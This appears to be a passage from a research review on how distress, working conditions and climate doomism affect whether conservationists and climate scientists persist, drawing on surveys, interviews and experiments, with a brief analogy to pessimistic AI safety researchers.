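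The answers don't show whether students were leaning toward climate work or away from it, since a student who plans to become a climate scientist and one who has decided that the subject is too depressing could both say that they consider climate change "almost always". Anxious students were more likely to cope by seeking information or taking action, which makes it more plausible that they were leaning toward it. Anxiety had clearly not kept all of them out of environmental degrees. But Daeninck and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, so the study can't show whether anxious people chose these degrees or the degrees made them anxious.

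A smaller study of younger people suggests the opposite. For a Swiss master's thesis, *Effet de l’éco-anxiété sur la relation entre la sensibilité écologique*, Duay (2024) surveyed 200 secondary-school pupils. Pupils with more eco-anxiety, meaning distress about environmental problems in general, reported more difficulty taking environmental and social concerns into account when choosing a career. So did pupils who cared more about the environment, partly because they were more anxious. Duay did not follow the pupils to see what they chose. Pupils who find it difficult to take these concerns into account may still do so, and those who do not care about the environment have little reason to find it difficult.

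Some of the pressure may come from teaching. São Pedro, Trierveiler-Pereira and Baltazar (2022), in *Adapt conservation biology teaching to address eco-anxiety in students*, surveyed 250 biology undergraduates at six public universities in Brazil. Most said that studying environmental problems worsened their mental health to some degree, and the vast majority said that their professors' personal opinions influenced how they saw their own prospects. This supports the first step in Swaisgood and Sheppard's argument, that students notice the mood of the profession. Yet most of the students were excited about looking for solutions, and many were optimistic about working as biologists, though the survey did not include students who had already left.

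São Pedro and colleagues advise lecturers to balance bad news with recent achievements, end classes on a positive example when possible, and set assignments that have students look for practical solutions. They also advise against suggesting that the future rests on the students' generation alone. More controversially, they suggest softening or leaving out catastrophic data when students are in low spirits, while making up for any harm to their education. They ask lecturers who feel hopeless to consider whether this is the right time to teach the subject.

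The three lecturers based their advice on classroom experience and conversations with students, and did not test it. Leaving out data seems the riskiest part, because future conservationists will need to know how bad things are, and a student who finds out later may trust the profession less. Students may not want to avoid the subject either. *It should not only be technical education* surveyed 157 students in sustainability-related subjects at universities in Helsinki, Warsaw and Uppsala. The students described feelings from sadness to hope, and, as the title suggests, some wanted more than technical teaching.

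Part of the case for hopeful teaching rests on research into everyday behaviour. NAAEE's *Hope Is Important for Engaging Young People in Environmental Issues* summarises a study that São Pedro and colleagues cite. In that study, young people who took climate change seriously and also saw goals within reach were more likely to take steps such as saving energy. Hope based on denying the problem did not have the same association. Saving energy is a much smaller commitment than a career, though, and it may itself make people more hopeful.

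*The effect of group counseling on hope* (2025) is more directly about careers. It measured students' hope before and after a sustainability internship programme, and reports that taking part affected both their hope and their ability to turn it into steps towards a career. A before-and-after comparison cannot by itself separate the programme's effect from other changes in the students' lives. An internship also offers experience and contacts, which could help students take those steps whether or not their hope changed.

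Randomised tests are feasible. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* describes a randomised trial of a short video meant to influence how young people feel about climate change and what they intend to do. A university could randomly assign sections of an introductory conservation course to hopeful or conventional teaching, with the same facts in both. It could then count how many students in each group later applied for conservation jobs and how many got them.

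## Distress, working conditions and who stays

More than a quarter of the conservationists in a large international survey were in moderate or severe distress. Their distress was much more closely related to their jobs and temperaments than to their expectations for nature. Climate scientists often report grief and anxiety too, but most of those in a Chilean survey said their concerns rarely interfered with their work. No published study in either field seems to have tested whether expecting failure makes people leave.

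### How distressed conservationists are

The main evidence comes from Pienkowski, Keane and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting conservationists' mental health through better working conditions*. They analysed answers from 2,311 conservation professionals working in 122 countries. The answers came from the same online survey, run in 2019 and 2020, as the findings on optimism. The researchers measured psychological distress, which is emotional disturbance that impairs daily life, using the Kessler-10, a questionnaire about how often people experience ten symptoms. Each answer scores from 1 ("none of the time") to 5 ("all of the time"), so totals run from 10 to 50. A total of 25 to 29 suggests moderate distress, and 30 or more suggests severe distress.

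The average score was 20.9 and the median was 20, which is what someone would score by choosing the second-lowest answer to every question. In total, 27.8% of respondents scored in the moderate (14.8%) or severe (13.0%) range. These scores do not diagnose mental illness or show that conservationists are worse off than other people. Thomas Pienkowski told Mongabay in 2026 that "we don't really have the data" for a comparison with the general public.

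Pienkowski and colleagues also warn against applying the 27.8% to the whole profession, because respondents chose to take part. Distressed people may have been more eager than others to answer questions about their wellbeing, or too tired to answer them. The pandemic is less likely to have skewed the figure than one might expect, since people who answered before 2020 were about as distressed as those who answered later.

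Exhaustion also seems common. *From burnout to engagement* (Loffeld, Black and Humle, 2025) reports a separate survey of 561 conservation professionals in 98 countries, also conducted mostly in 2019. At least once a week, 52% felt mentally exhausted, 41% felt emotionally drained and 25% felt cynical about whether their work contributed anything. Of these, cynicism is the closest to expecting failure, although someone can doubt their own contribution and still expect conservation to succeed. Respondents were also highly engaged in their work, averaging 5.26 on a scale from 1 to 7, so many were apparently both tired and enthusiastic.

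### Effort, reward and optimism

To measure working conditions, Pienkowski and colleagues adapted a questionnaire on effort-reward imbalance, a ratio that compares what a job demands with what it gives back. The idea, which Johannes Siegrist developed in 1996, is that people expect rewards for their efforts and suffer when the rewards fall short. Six questions covered efforts, including heavy workloads, a lack of resources and the risk that the employer would not exist in five years. Nine covered rewards, including pay, job security, respect and satisfaction with one's own contribution to conservation. The formula is:

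imbalance = effort total ÷ (reward total × c)

Here c is the number of effort questions divided by the number of reward questions, or 6 ÷ 9 = 2/3. Suppose a ranger on a short contract scores 3 on each effort question and 2 on each reward question. Both of her totals are 18, so without the correction her ratio would be 1, but only because there are more reward questions. With the correction, it is 18 ÷ (18 × 2/3) = 1.5, which means her average effort score is one and a half times her average reward score. If a permanent contract and a pay rise lifted her reward total to 27, the ratio would fall to 1.

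The average ratio in the survey was 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so this ranger would be one standard deviation above average. People with her ratio reported 0.27 standard deviations more distress than people with an average ratio, or roughly two points on the Kessler scale.

Optimism about conservation had a much weaker association with distress:

| Characteristic | Who is compared | Difference in distress |
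|---|---|---|
| Optimism about conservation | People one standard deviation above average, with the average | 0.05 standard deviations lower |
| Dispositional optimism | People one standard deviation above average, with the average | 0.29 lower |
| Effort-reward imbalance | People one standard deviation above average, with the average | 0.27 higher |
| Satisfaction with one's own contribution | People who said they were satisfied, with those who said they were not | 0.24 lower |

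The 0.24 for satisfaction with one's contribution compares people who agree with people who disagree, a gap that is probably wider than the one standard deviation used for the other figures. A fairer comparison is with the difference between people one standard deviation above average in conservation optimism and people one standard deviation below, which is 0.10, still less than half of 0.24. The researchers estimated the 0.24 in a second model, which used the separate questions about efforts and rewards instead of the overall ratio. Satisfaction with one's contribution is one of the nine rewards, so the 0.24 and the 0.27 partly measure the same thing and cannot be added together.

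Conservationists thus seem to be less troubled by their country's prospects than by doubts about their own usefulness. Many are pleased with their own work but unhappy about the state of nature. In *Balancing making a difference with making a living in the conservation sector*, Pienkowski, Keane and colleagues (2021) asked 2,694 people in the same survey which goals mattered to them and how satisfied they were with progress. Making a meaningful contribution to conservation mattered to about 94%, and just over half of those were satisfied with their progress. Stopping human-driven species loss mattered to 72%, of whom only 16% were satisfied.

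The small figure for conservation optimism should be read cautiously because it is adjusted for dispositional optimism, and the two are related. If years of bad news about nature made people gloomier about life in general, this adjustment would hide part of the damage, although dispositional optimism usually changes little over a lifetime. The Kessler-10 also includes a question about feeling hopeless. People who are pessimistic by temperament may be more likely to report hopelessness whatever their job, which could exaggerate the importance of temperament.

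More importantly for AI safety researchers who fear catastrophe, the questions about optimism were about missed targets, not total loss. If only a few respondents believed everything was lost, they could have been extremely distressed without changing the average much.

It is also unclear whether low satisfaction causes distress or the reverse, since exhausted people may judge their own work harshly. The evidence about cause is better for working conditions. Pienkowski and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of eight studies that followed 84,963 employees in various occupations. Those with a worse balance of effort and reward were more likely to have poor mental health later. A survey of 280 staff at three conservation organisations, in Cambodia, India and South Africa, found the same association between imbalance and distress, but it was not designed to show which came first.

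Loffeld and colleagues' results also suggest that burnout depends more on the resources a job provides than on the demands it makes. Conservationists with useful information, supportive colleagues and fair treatment reported much less burnout. Each standard deviation increase in these resources was associated with 0.55 standard deviations less burnout. After adjusting for resources, the researchers found no clear association between burnout and workload or other demands. But their questions about emotional demands covered only dealing with people, not the strain of watching a species disappear, so the study cannot show how much that strain adds to burnout.

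In 2021, Pienkowski and colleagues analysed 426 comments in which conservationists wrote freely about the challenges and rewards of their work. Of these, 143 concerned livelihoods, including money and security, and most were negative. One respondent complained that employers underpay people who love their jobs, and added, "My landlord, alas, does not accept passion as a payment method." Thirty people mentioned that slow progress, whether towards conservation goals or personal ones, had demotivated them, and three said that progress had motivated them. The question did not ask about motivation, though, so these numbers do not measure how common either experience is.

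### Why experienced conservationists are less distressed

Experienced conservationists are less hopeful about conservation than newcomers, but they are also less distressed. People with five years in the field reported 0.19 standard deviations more distress than people with 15 years. If expecting failure were a major cause of distress, the more experienced group should be more distressed.

The difference in optimism is far too small to have much effect on distress. People with 25 years in conservation are a third of a standard deviation less optimistic than people with five, which, going by the 0.05 association, should make them about 0.02 standard deviations more distressed. But if distress falls steadily with experience, they would be 0.38 standard deviations less distressed, so something other than optimism must explain the difference.

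Experienced people were less distressed even after Pienkowski and colleagues allowed for effort-reward imbalance, which includes job security and pay. The same was true in the model that treated job security, pay and satisfaction with one's contribution separately. The researchers expected people with longer careers to have more secure and better-paid posts, and many surely do. But better jobs can explain the remaining difference only if the questions failed to capture what makes those jobs better.

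Age is harder to rule out as an explanation for some of the apparent benefit of a long career in conservation. People generally become less distressed as they get older, and the researchers left age out of their main models because it overlapped so much with experience.

Experienced people may also judge themselves by different standards. In the 2021 analysis, Pienkowski and colleagues estimated that someone with 30 years in conservation was 53% more likely than someone with five to be satisfied with progress towards individual goals, such as making a contribution or earning money. The more experienced person was 37% less likely to be satisfied with progress towards collective goals. Perhaps people learn to take satisfaction from what they can control, or perhaps they have just had more time to achieve something.

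Survivor bias could produce the entire difference in distress. Suppose distress follows a bell curve among people with five years' experience, and each person's level never changes. If only the most distressed tenth left over the next ten years, average distress among those remaining would be about 0.19 standard deviations lower, the same as the gap in the survey. The average would still fall by about 0.18 if leaving were less closely tied to distress, with 50% of the more distressed half and 20% of the less distressed half leaving.

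These departure rates are invented, but they do not seem unrealistic for a decade in a field with short contracts and low pay. The survey results are therefore equally consistent with people getting used to the profession and with the profession slowly driving out those who suffer most.

Either way, the people who leave may not be the ones who are pessimistic about nature. Distress and conservation optimism are only weakly related, so losing the most distressed people would barely change average optimism among those who stay, and bad news could then lower it. A large exodus of pessimists is less likely, because it should have left experienced conservationists more optimistic than newcomers, which the survey did not find. The survey cannot rule out a smaller exodus.

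### How climate scientists cope

There is less research on climate scientists' distress. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* (Calabria and Marks, 2024) searched five databases and found about 20 relevant publications, only seven of which reported original data. The review's most quoted figure comes from a 2021 *Nature* poll, in which 61% of 92 IPCC authors said they had felt anxiety, grief or distress because of climate change, and 21% said they felt it frequently. Fewer than half of the IPCC authors contacted answered the poll, so the true share could be quite different.

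In the same poll, according to Calabria and Marks, 41% of scientists said climate change had influenced where they chose to live, and 17% said it had influenced decisions about having children. They report nothing from the poll about whether anyone had considered leaving climate science.

Swissinfo's *Switzerland's climate researchers reveal the emotional side of science* reports that 72% of the 80 researchers surveyed felt emotionally affected by their work or by the changing climate, 31% of them several times a week. Although almost all of them thought the 1.5°C goal was unrealistic, most had not given up, with 36% describing themselves as alarmed but determined and 35% as cautiously optimistic. Another 27% were deeply pessimistic, disengaged or emotionally fatigued. The 27% doesn't show how many were disengaged, which matters because a deeply pessimistic scientist may still be working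 as hard as ever.

Sonia Seneviratne, a climate scientist at ETH Zurich, told Swissinfo that she had been more pessimistic 20 years ago, before the technology to cut emissions existed. She is still discouraged by politics and frustrated that governments struggle to make rational decisions. Her colleague Reto Knutti, who has worked in the field for nearly 30 years, said that he had developed ways to deal with his emotions and, unlike some of his students, did not feel anxious.

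The best data on whether such feelings disrupt work come from Chile. *Climate change anxiety in the scientific community* (Sapiains, Azócar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 249 researchers who worked on climate change. When the survey defined climate anxiety and asked how often people felt it, 47% answered "frequently" or "every day". But the same researchers averaged only 1.94 out of 5 on a longer questionnaire about specific effects, such as lost sleep and trouble concentrating. The definition may have encouraged people to say they had climate anxiety, or many may be distressed in a way that doesn't disrupt their lives.

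About 27% of the Chilean researchers said that concerns about climate change sometimes interfered with getting work done, another 4% said they always or almost always did, and the remaining 69% said they never or almost never did. Sapiains and colleagues did not measure what the researchers produced, and those too anxious to work may also have been too anxious to answer the survey.

As in conservation, people with longer careers seemed calmer. Chilean researchers who had studied climate change for more than ten years scored 1.70 on the questionnaire, compared with 1.98 for those who had studied it for less than two years, a gap of nearly half a standard deviation. However, experience made no clear difference to how much anxiety disrupted people's work and social lives. Sapiains and colleagues suggest that senior researchers may have learned to cope, but note that the generations may differ.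 Anxious researchers could also have left the field before reaching ten years.

A little evidence on the same people over time points the other way. The Australian project "Is This How You Feel?" collected letters from climate scientists about their emotions, and some of them wrote again later. Calabria and Marks report that fear and anger came up more often in the second letters. Mentions of hope increased too, but less of that hope rested on specific signs of progress and more of it was wishful. People who write a second letter may be more willing to describe their feelings. Still, the letters are a reason to doubt that climate scientists generally grow calmer as they age.

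Many climate scientists keep their feelings away from their work. Some of those in Calabria and Marks's review said the same weather pattern could delight them as professionals and frighten them in private. One expert described keeping emotions "in a box in my head". Others joked about disaster, or avoided thinking about the consequences of warming except when they had to.

Suppressing their emotions may help climate scientists carry on, since constant thoughts of catastrophe could be paralysing. But it may also harm them. Calabria and Marks cite research on people other than climate scientists, in which those who habitually hid their emotions were more likely to have a depressed mood. They also cite a theory that controlling emotions uses up limited mental resources, which could eventually lead to burnout. Nobody seems to have followed climate scientists for long enough to find out whether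 those who suppress their emotions stay longer or leave sooner.

Suppression also makes surveys harder to interpret. If scientists learn not to dwell on their feelings, or not to admit to them, the experienced ones will report less distress even if they are no happier. Calabria and Marks describe a profession that expects stoicism. In one set of interviews, a scientist said that anyone demoralized by public attacks is "no longer a climate scientist". The scientist may have meant only that the job requires toughness, but if demoralized people do leave the field, interviews with working climate scientists will mostly reach those who can tolerate the attacks.

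Other scientists cope by doing something practical, such as teaching, cutting their own emissions or working on solutions. In one survey, 215 Lithuanian climate experts tended to focus on solving the problem and rarely explored their own feelings. In another set of 16 interviews, some people had accepted that humanity had failed to stop climate change, and this seemed to bring them a kind of inner peace. The interviewer wondered whether to call it acceptance or resignation. The difference matters for persistence, because someone who accepts failure on the main goal may still work hard to limit the damage, but someone resigned to it may not.

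Conservationists describe similar ways of carrying on. Loffeld, Black and colleagues (2022), in *What makes conservationists persevere?*, interviewed 22 people who had worked in poorer countries with rich wildlife. All of them found the work interesting or enjoyable, and 18 described it as a calling. One said, "It's not even conceivable for me to be doing something that's not conservation." Half said that achievements motivated or energised them. One person was encouraged by seeing a community change its behaviour, a success that can happen even while the national figures get worse.

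People in those interviews also described problems that a more hopeful outlook would not solve. They were frustrated by unfair salaries, recruitment and promotion, and some had paid for conservation work themselves. Their coping strategies included setting goals, reflecting on their work and choosing tasks that matched their values. But everyone interviewed had recently worked in conservation. To learn whether these strategies help people persevere, the researchers would also have to interview people who had used them and left anyway.

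### Who leaves

Conservationists often say that distressed people are more likely to quit. Mongabay's *Emotional and psychological stresses beleaguer conservation professionals* (2026), a commentary by Vik Mohan and Nerissa Chao, argues that chronic stress makes people more likely to give up on their aspirations and leave. In another article, Mohan, a doctor who has spent 20 years in conservation, told Mongabay that he sees people "just very quietly giving up". Neither article has figures on departures.

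The link between distress and leaving may be weak. *The Impact of Job Demands, Job Resources, and Organisational Justice* examined people who care for animals, many of whom also consider their work a calling. Those with worse mental health were more likely to intend to leave their role and their profession, but the association was weak. Physical health was not significantly associated with either intention. People may also intend to leave for years without doing so, particularly if they have few other options or cannot imagine another life.

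If expecting failure drives people out mainly by distressing them, the effect is probably small. Suppose that one standard deviation more distress goes with a 0.2 standard deviation stronger intention to leave. Someone one standard deviation less optimistic about conservation would be 0.05 standard deviations more distressed, so their intention to leave would be only 0.01 standard deviations stronger. Even if both true associations were three times as large, the difference would be less than 0.1 standard deviations.

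But people can leave a failing cause without being distressed. A marine biologist might calmly conclude that her reef will die whatever she does, and retrain as a nurse because she would be more useful in a hospital. The expectancy-value model predicts this kind of departure. Surveys of distress would miss her, because she might have reported little distress on the Kessler-10 even on the day she resigned.

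Individual accounts show how hard it would be to classify such departures. The conservation magazine ECOS published *Admitting defeat*, an essay in which a conservationist explains their decision to quit. The title suggests that the writer has stopped believing conservation can succeed, and much of the complaint is about paperwork and about governments that constantly consult conservationists but never listen to the answers. In a survey of reasons for leaving, the writer could honestly tick both "poor working conditions" and "lack of progress".

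Jessie Panazzolo, founder of a support group called Lonely Conservationists, told Mongabay about a student who changed majors after hearing a prominent conservationist say there was no use starting a career in the field. Swaisgood and Sheppard feared almost exactly this, but it is one second-hand story, and the student may already have had doubts about pay or job prospects.

The University of Oxford's *Understanding why conservation professionals stay in or leave the conservation sector* outlines a plan to survey and interview current conservationists, people who have left, and people who have taught conservationists at master's level. The aim is to find out which groups are more likely to leave, and why people leave or stay. The project page gives no results. Former conservationists would be describing their reasons from memory, and they may find it easier to say that the cause was hopeless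 than that they could not get a permanent job, or the reverse.

A Mongabay commentary from March 2026 argues that if distress alone determined who stays, conservation "would already look far thinner than it does". The writer thinks that people stay when they can see that their work has an effect, for example when patrols reduce poaching or fish return to a protected reef. This fits the finding that people who are satisfied with their own contribution are less distressed. But the size of the profession is poor evidence that people are staying. Panazzolo points out that when someone leaves, many others are usually willing to take their place. An organisation with 100 posts stays the same size whether it loses and replaces five people a year or 30.

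The first organisation would be worse at conservation than the second, because it would have fewer people who remember what failed ten years ago and would spend more of its time training newcomers. The loss would be greatest in senior posts, which employers already find harder to fill than junior ones.

People can also keep their jobs and do less, which an employer who counted only resignations would miss. Loffeld and colleagues found that conservationists with more burnout rated their own performance of core tasks lower, by 0.17 standard deviations for each standard deviation of burnout. These self-ratings may not match actual performance. Burnout also includes both exhaustion and cynicism about whether the work contributes anything, so the estimate cannot show how much of any lost performance comes from cynicism.

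### Job cuts as a rival explanation

Many recent departures resulted from job cuts rather than a loss of motivation. Loffeld and colleagues write that cuts to USAID, the US government's foreign aid agency, caused immediate and widespread job losses across hundreds of conservation projects in 2025. Cuts to US research jobs in 2025 and 2026 also make departures from climate science hard to interpret, because people who lost their jobs may still care about the goal and expect to reach it.

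A simple count of leavers would not separate people who lost hope from people who lost their posts. Imagine a group of 1,000 climate researchers, of whom 50 leave in a normal year. If budget cuts abolish another 100 posts and those researchers find no other work in the field, departures triple to 150 without anyone having lost hope. A count can also understate despair. If 20 of the people who lose their posts had been about to resign in despair, they will appear in the records only as redundancies.

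Asking researchers about their expectations would not be enough to separate these causes, because the same political decisions can eliminate jobs and make researchers less hopeful. Seneviratne, for example, was discouraged partly by the US government's decision to reduce support for renewable energy. A researcher who hears such news in the same month that her grant is cancelled may become more pessimistic and then leave. In the data, her pessimism would seem to predict her departure, even if she would have stayed had she kept the grant.

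The cuts could still help researchers separate the effect of losing funding from the effect of expecting failure, because some people lost their funding while others in the same specialty kept theirs, and all of them heard the same bad news about the climate and politics. If departures rose only among those who lost their funding, money would be the more likely cause. If people with secure posts also began to leave, especially if the most pessimistic left first, that would be much better evidence that expected failure drives people out. Researchers would need to know how hopeful people were before the cuts. They would also have to ask those who lost their jobs whether they had looked for another in the same field, because a person can be forced out of a post and then choose not to come back.

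## Climate doomism and its effect on action

Climate doomism is the belief that it is too late to prevent climate catastrophe. Critics say it makes people give up. Hardly any studies have tested this directly. In the interviews that come closest, some scientists who expected society to collapse were still taking part in civil disobedience.

Doomism is the view of climate change closest to what the most pessimistic people in AI safety expect. It is much bleaker than the forecast of most IPCC authors, who expect the world to miss its climate targets.

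Doomists seem to be a small minority. *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?*, by Ross, reports a survey of 1,431 Canadians in August and September 2025. Only 11–12% believed that climate action no longer matters, but respondents estimated that 42% of Canadians believed this. Among Bluesky users, up to 37% called themselves doomers. In July 2025, the environmentalist David Suzuki had declared the fight against climate change lost. Although 79% of Canadians know his name, only about 18% remembered the headline. Just over half of those had discussed it with others, and their most common reactions were frustration, helplessness and anxiety. Ross calls for research into whether doomism affects what people do about the climate.

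The size of the minority depends on the question. *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* classifies 11.1% of older people in England as "risk-aware but fatalistic", close to the Canadian figure. But Swissinfo reports that 29% of Swiss respondents in a 31-country survey said it was "too late to do anything", more than in neighbouring countries. The Swiss were also more confident in their government's climate strategy. If the same people gave both answers, they are unlikely to have meant "too late" literally.

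### Who says it is too late

Guy McPherson, a professor emeritus of natural resources at the University of Arizona, makes the most extreme claim. In 2016 he said he could not imagine a human being left on the planet in ten years, a remark gleefully recalled in Issues & Insights' *Humanity Has Only A Few More Months To Live* (2026). The year 2026 is nearly over, and the forecast has failed. According to Daily Kos' *They keep moving the end forward* (2014), McPherson had earlier put the date at about 2030, partly because he said 28 self-reinforcing feedback loops were already under way. Radio Ecoshock says he also cites a dying ocean and failing nuclear power plants as causes.

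A self-reinforcing feedback is a process that warming sets off and that then adds to the warming, as when thawing permafrost releases methane. Such processes are real, but having many of them does not make warming unstoppable. If the feedbacks together return a fraction f of each degree of warming as further warming, the total is:

total warming = direct warming ÷ (1 − f)

If 28 feedbacks each return 1% of any warming as further warming, f is 0.28, and 1°C of direct warming grows to about 1.4°C and stops. Warming runs away only if f reaches 1. McPherson would therefore have to show how strong the feedbacks are in combination, and listing them does not show this. Newshub's *Scientists secretly believe we're all going to die soon* (2018) found little support for his ideas among scientists, and many articles accusing him of misunderstanding some climate facts and misrepresenting others.

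Jem Bendell, a British sustainability professor, predicts the collapse of societies rather than human extinction, a milder claim that has had more influence on activists. In *Deep Adaptation*, a self-published 2018 paper, he argued that "we face inevitable near-term societal collapse", as quoted by the environmental website Resilience. He concluded that people should prepare for unrest and a breakdown of normal life. His readers can still act on this advice because a collapse, unlike extinction, would leave survivors.

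Some of the sharpest criticism came from within the climate movement. Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt (2020), in *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation*, wrote as scientists and as members of activist groups such as Extinction Rebellion, which had given Bendell a platform. They said the claim that runaway climate change has made collapse inevitable is wrong and undermines the movement. But they accepted that some form of collapse is plausible unless governments take enormous measures. So they disagree with Bendell about whether the chance of avoiding collapse is small or zero.

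In *The worst argument to try to win* (2020), Bendell says he invited climate scientists to comment on his paper, and he answers two who did, Gavin Schmidt of NASA and Wolfgang Knorr of Lund University. He has since pointed to hundreds of scientists and scholars who also think it is too late to make present-day societies sustainable. But climate science alone cannot show that collapse is inevitable, because whether societies collapse depends on what governments and ordinary people do as the planet warms.

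Critics sometimes apply the word "doomism" to people who have not given up. Live Science's *Action on climate change faces new threat* accuses the climate scientist James Hansen of "soft doomism", and says some doomers think the world will need to cool the planet artificially. Someone who wants to try that may be wrong, but still thinks something could help. Studies that define doomism this loosely would count determined people as doomists and make doomism look less discouraging than it is.

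### The argument about giving up

The American climate scientist Michael Mann argued in 2021 that doomism may now threaten climate action more than outright denial does. If catastrophe were inevitable, nobody would have a reason to cut emissions, so doomists and deniers would end up equally inactive. Deniers were never going to campaign for cuts, but doomists accept the science and are often alarmed by it, so they are among the people who would otherwise have been most likely to act. *I have no future* also argues that despair undermines action and harms mental health.

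In the expectancy-value model, Mann's doomist has no motivation to try to prevent catastrophe, however much she values the climate, because she has no hope of success. But she might also want to delay the catastrophe, protect her neighbours from it or be able to face her grandchildren, and her chances of doing those things may still be good.

Other scientists deny that bleak judgements lead to defeatism. When The Guardian published its survey of IPCC authors in 2024, James Dyke of the University of Exeter said he had heard the argument that scientists should temper their messages to avoid causing despair. According to Common Dreams, he replied that he had not lost heart but was "pissed off and more determined to fight for a better world." His response doesn't quite contradict Mann, since someone fighting for a better world presumably thinks one is still possible.

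Bendell goes further in *Let’s tell the moodsplainers they’re wrong and then get back to work* (2023), denying that believing it is too late for some outcomes makes people give up on doing good. He complains that many psychological studies treat people as consumers and ignore what they might do politically. In *The biggest mistakes in climate communications, part 2*, he cites research in which a period of despair changed people's lives and radicalised them, and other research in which optimists about the climate did less. The Ecologist's *Is Deep Adaptation good science?* likewise says that anticipating collapse is leading activists to do things they might not have done before, but gives no figures. Mann and Bendell could both be right if despair makes some people give up and others protest. Researchers would have to count both groups to find out which reaction is more common.

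### Experiments and surveys of the public

The largest relevant experiment tested gloomy messages rather than doomism. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short interventions or to a control group, who read a passage from *Great Expectations*. People in the gloomy condition read a text with matching pictures, which said that climate change was happening faster than scientists had thought and that anyone worrying mainly about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface" of the possible terrors.

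The researchers then asked whether participants would share a message on social media about eating less meat and dairy. The gloomy text increased willingness to share by 12.1% compared with the control group (94% credible interval 9.8 to 14.6), more than any other intervention. This comparison excluded people who did not use social media, about a third of the sample.

The last task took more effort. Participants could look through pages of 60 numbers and pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page a participant finished, up to eight, and participants could stop whenever they liked. On average they finished 5.2 pages. People who had read the gloomy text appeared to plant fewer trees than the control group.

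This is weak evidence that gloom makes people talk more and do less. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the text may have made planting a few trees seem futile, but three other interventions also appeared to reduce tree planting, and two of them were not gloomy. In one, people read an invitation to work together on climate change. In the other, they wrote a letter to a child about what they were doing to protect the planet.

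The four interventions that reduced planting were also the ones that took longest, so participants may have had less patience left for the numbers. Some of the negative effects remained when the researchers adjusted for time, so impatience may not be the whole explanation. A group that read hopeful material about successful campaigns and a remaining "window of opportunity" planted no more trees than the control group.

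The gloomy text did not say that it was too late, so the experiment tests Mann's argument only indirectly. It also measured just a few minutes of effort, right after a few minutes of reading. Someone who has believed for years that catastrophe is certain might behave very differently.

Dean and Wilson (2022), in *Relationships between hope, optimism, and conservation engagement*, measured dispositional hope and optimism, which are lasting traits, in a representative sample of 4,285 Australians and related them to engagement with protecting the Great Barrier Reef. They concluded that dispositional hope can strengthen people's appraisal of both the challenges and the solutions, and thereby increase their engagement. This contradicts some conservationists' worry that hopeful people will underestimate the danger.

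This mildly supports Mann's side. But a person can be hopeful about life in general and still think the reef cannot be saved, and the study does not show how losing hope for the reef affects a person's engagement. Hopeful people may also be more willing to take part in activities of any kind.

University at Buffalo's *Study links climate anxiety to social media use* (2025) describes a January 2024 survey of 1,400 US adults that distinguished climate distress, meaning general concern and anxiety, from climate doom, the belief that climate change will cause social, political and economic systems to break down. People who believed more strongly in doom were more likely, not less, to support radical action such as sabotage, threatening chief executives or hacking fossil fuel companies. Distress was not associated with support for radical action, and neither distress nor doom was associated with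 support for authoritarian policies.

Approving of sabotage in a questionnaire takes no effort, and the survey did not measure whether respondents had taken any action. Its definition of doom also allowed for people who expected the worst but thought it could still be prevented. Many of those who supported sabotage presumably thought it might help. The result still counts against the idea that people who expect the worst become politically indifferent, although the researchers warn that a collective sense of doom could hinder climate action.

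Changes in public attitudes are hard to attribute to doomism. Ipsos' *People and Climate Change* reports that fewer people agreed in 2026 than in 2021 that individuals who fail to act on climate change are failing future generations. Agreement fell in every country that Ipsos surveyed in both years. Fatalism might explain some of the decline, but Ipsos points to more immediate worries. In its 31-country survey, 74% of respondents were concerned about rising energy costs.

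### Scientists who expect collapse

Interviews are more useful than surveys of the public as evidence that someone can believe it is too late and keep working. For *Climate futures* (2024), Finnerty, Piazza and Levine interviewed 27 environmentally concerned natural and social scientists in 2022. Ten had taken direct action that could get them arrested, and six had been arrested at least once.

One marine ecologist could see only suffering, chaos and death ahead. He still felt obliged, as a father and grandfather, to commit civil disobedience despite the legal risk, and said he would lose his self-respect if he didn't. He did not claim that it worked. He said he concentrated on the process and left the result to fate or a higher power. To keep functioning, he avoided picturing his grandchildren's future and always carried a novel.

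On the expectancy-value model, he is motivated by acting according to his conscience, which he can be fairly sure of achieving. He also had goals smaller than saving civilisation. He joked that he was at least saving the future for the rats, worms and roaches, and took some comfort in thinking that life would recover after people were gone. Even he spoke at one point of what would happen "if we don't turn this around", so he may not have ruled out success completely.

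A psychologist in the same study had the same expectation but drew a very different conclusion. She had begun preparing for the collapse of society about ten years earlier, and had bought a house where her family could grow and preserve their own food. She had picked out people to live nearby, including a doctor and an architect, and planned to teach her daughters to defend themselves. She was working hard, but to survive the collapse rather than prevent it, and a measure of effort alone would not show this difference.

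An ecologist who thought civilisation could collapse within a few decades was protesting partly in the hope of postponing the collapse until after his death. He called this selfish, but it gave him a goal he might reach. Finnerty and colleagues found that scientists who described the future as fixed justified a narrower range of actions than those who thought people could still delay or change it. Those who saw the future as fixed talked about moral duty or preparing to survive. The others also argued that protest could work, and some who thought the future was still open put their faith in technology.

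The interviews show that expecting collapse does not always end a person's efforts, but they can't show how often it does. Finnerty and colleagues recruited interviewees through a survey about scientists' activism, and nearly half of them belonged to direct-action groups. A scientist who had decided it was too late and given up would have been much less likely to volunteer. The researchers also interviewed each person only once, so the ecologist who was still protesting in 2022 may have stopped by 2024.

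### Which scientists take action

A much larger survey, *Climate change engagement of scientists* by Dablander, Sachisthal and colleagues, covers both activist and non-activist scientists. It analysed answers from 9,220 researchers in 115 countries, from all fields and career stages. The team had emailed more than 250,000 academics, so fewer than 4% replied, and those already involved in climate action were probably more likely to do so.

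Many more scientists were willing to act than had acted:

| Activity | Had done it | Willing to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Climate advocacy | 29% | 58% |
| Legal protest | 23% | 47% |
| Civil disobedience | 10% | 45% |

Worry does not explain who acted. According to UC San Diego, where one of the researchers works, 83% of respondents were worried about climate change and 91% thought mitigating it required fundamental changes to social, political and economic systems. Even if every advocate was worried, about two thirds of the worried scientists had not taken part in advocacy. Changing personal habits was more common, as 69% of respondents drove less and 51% flew less.

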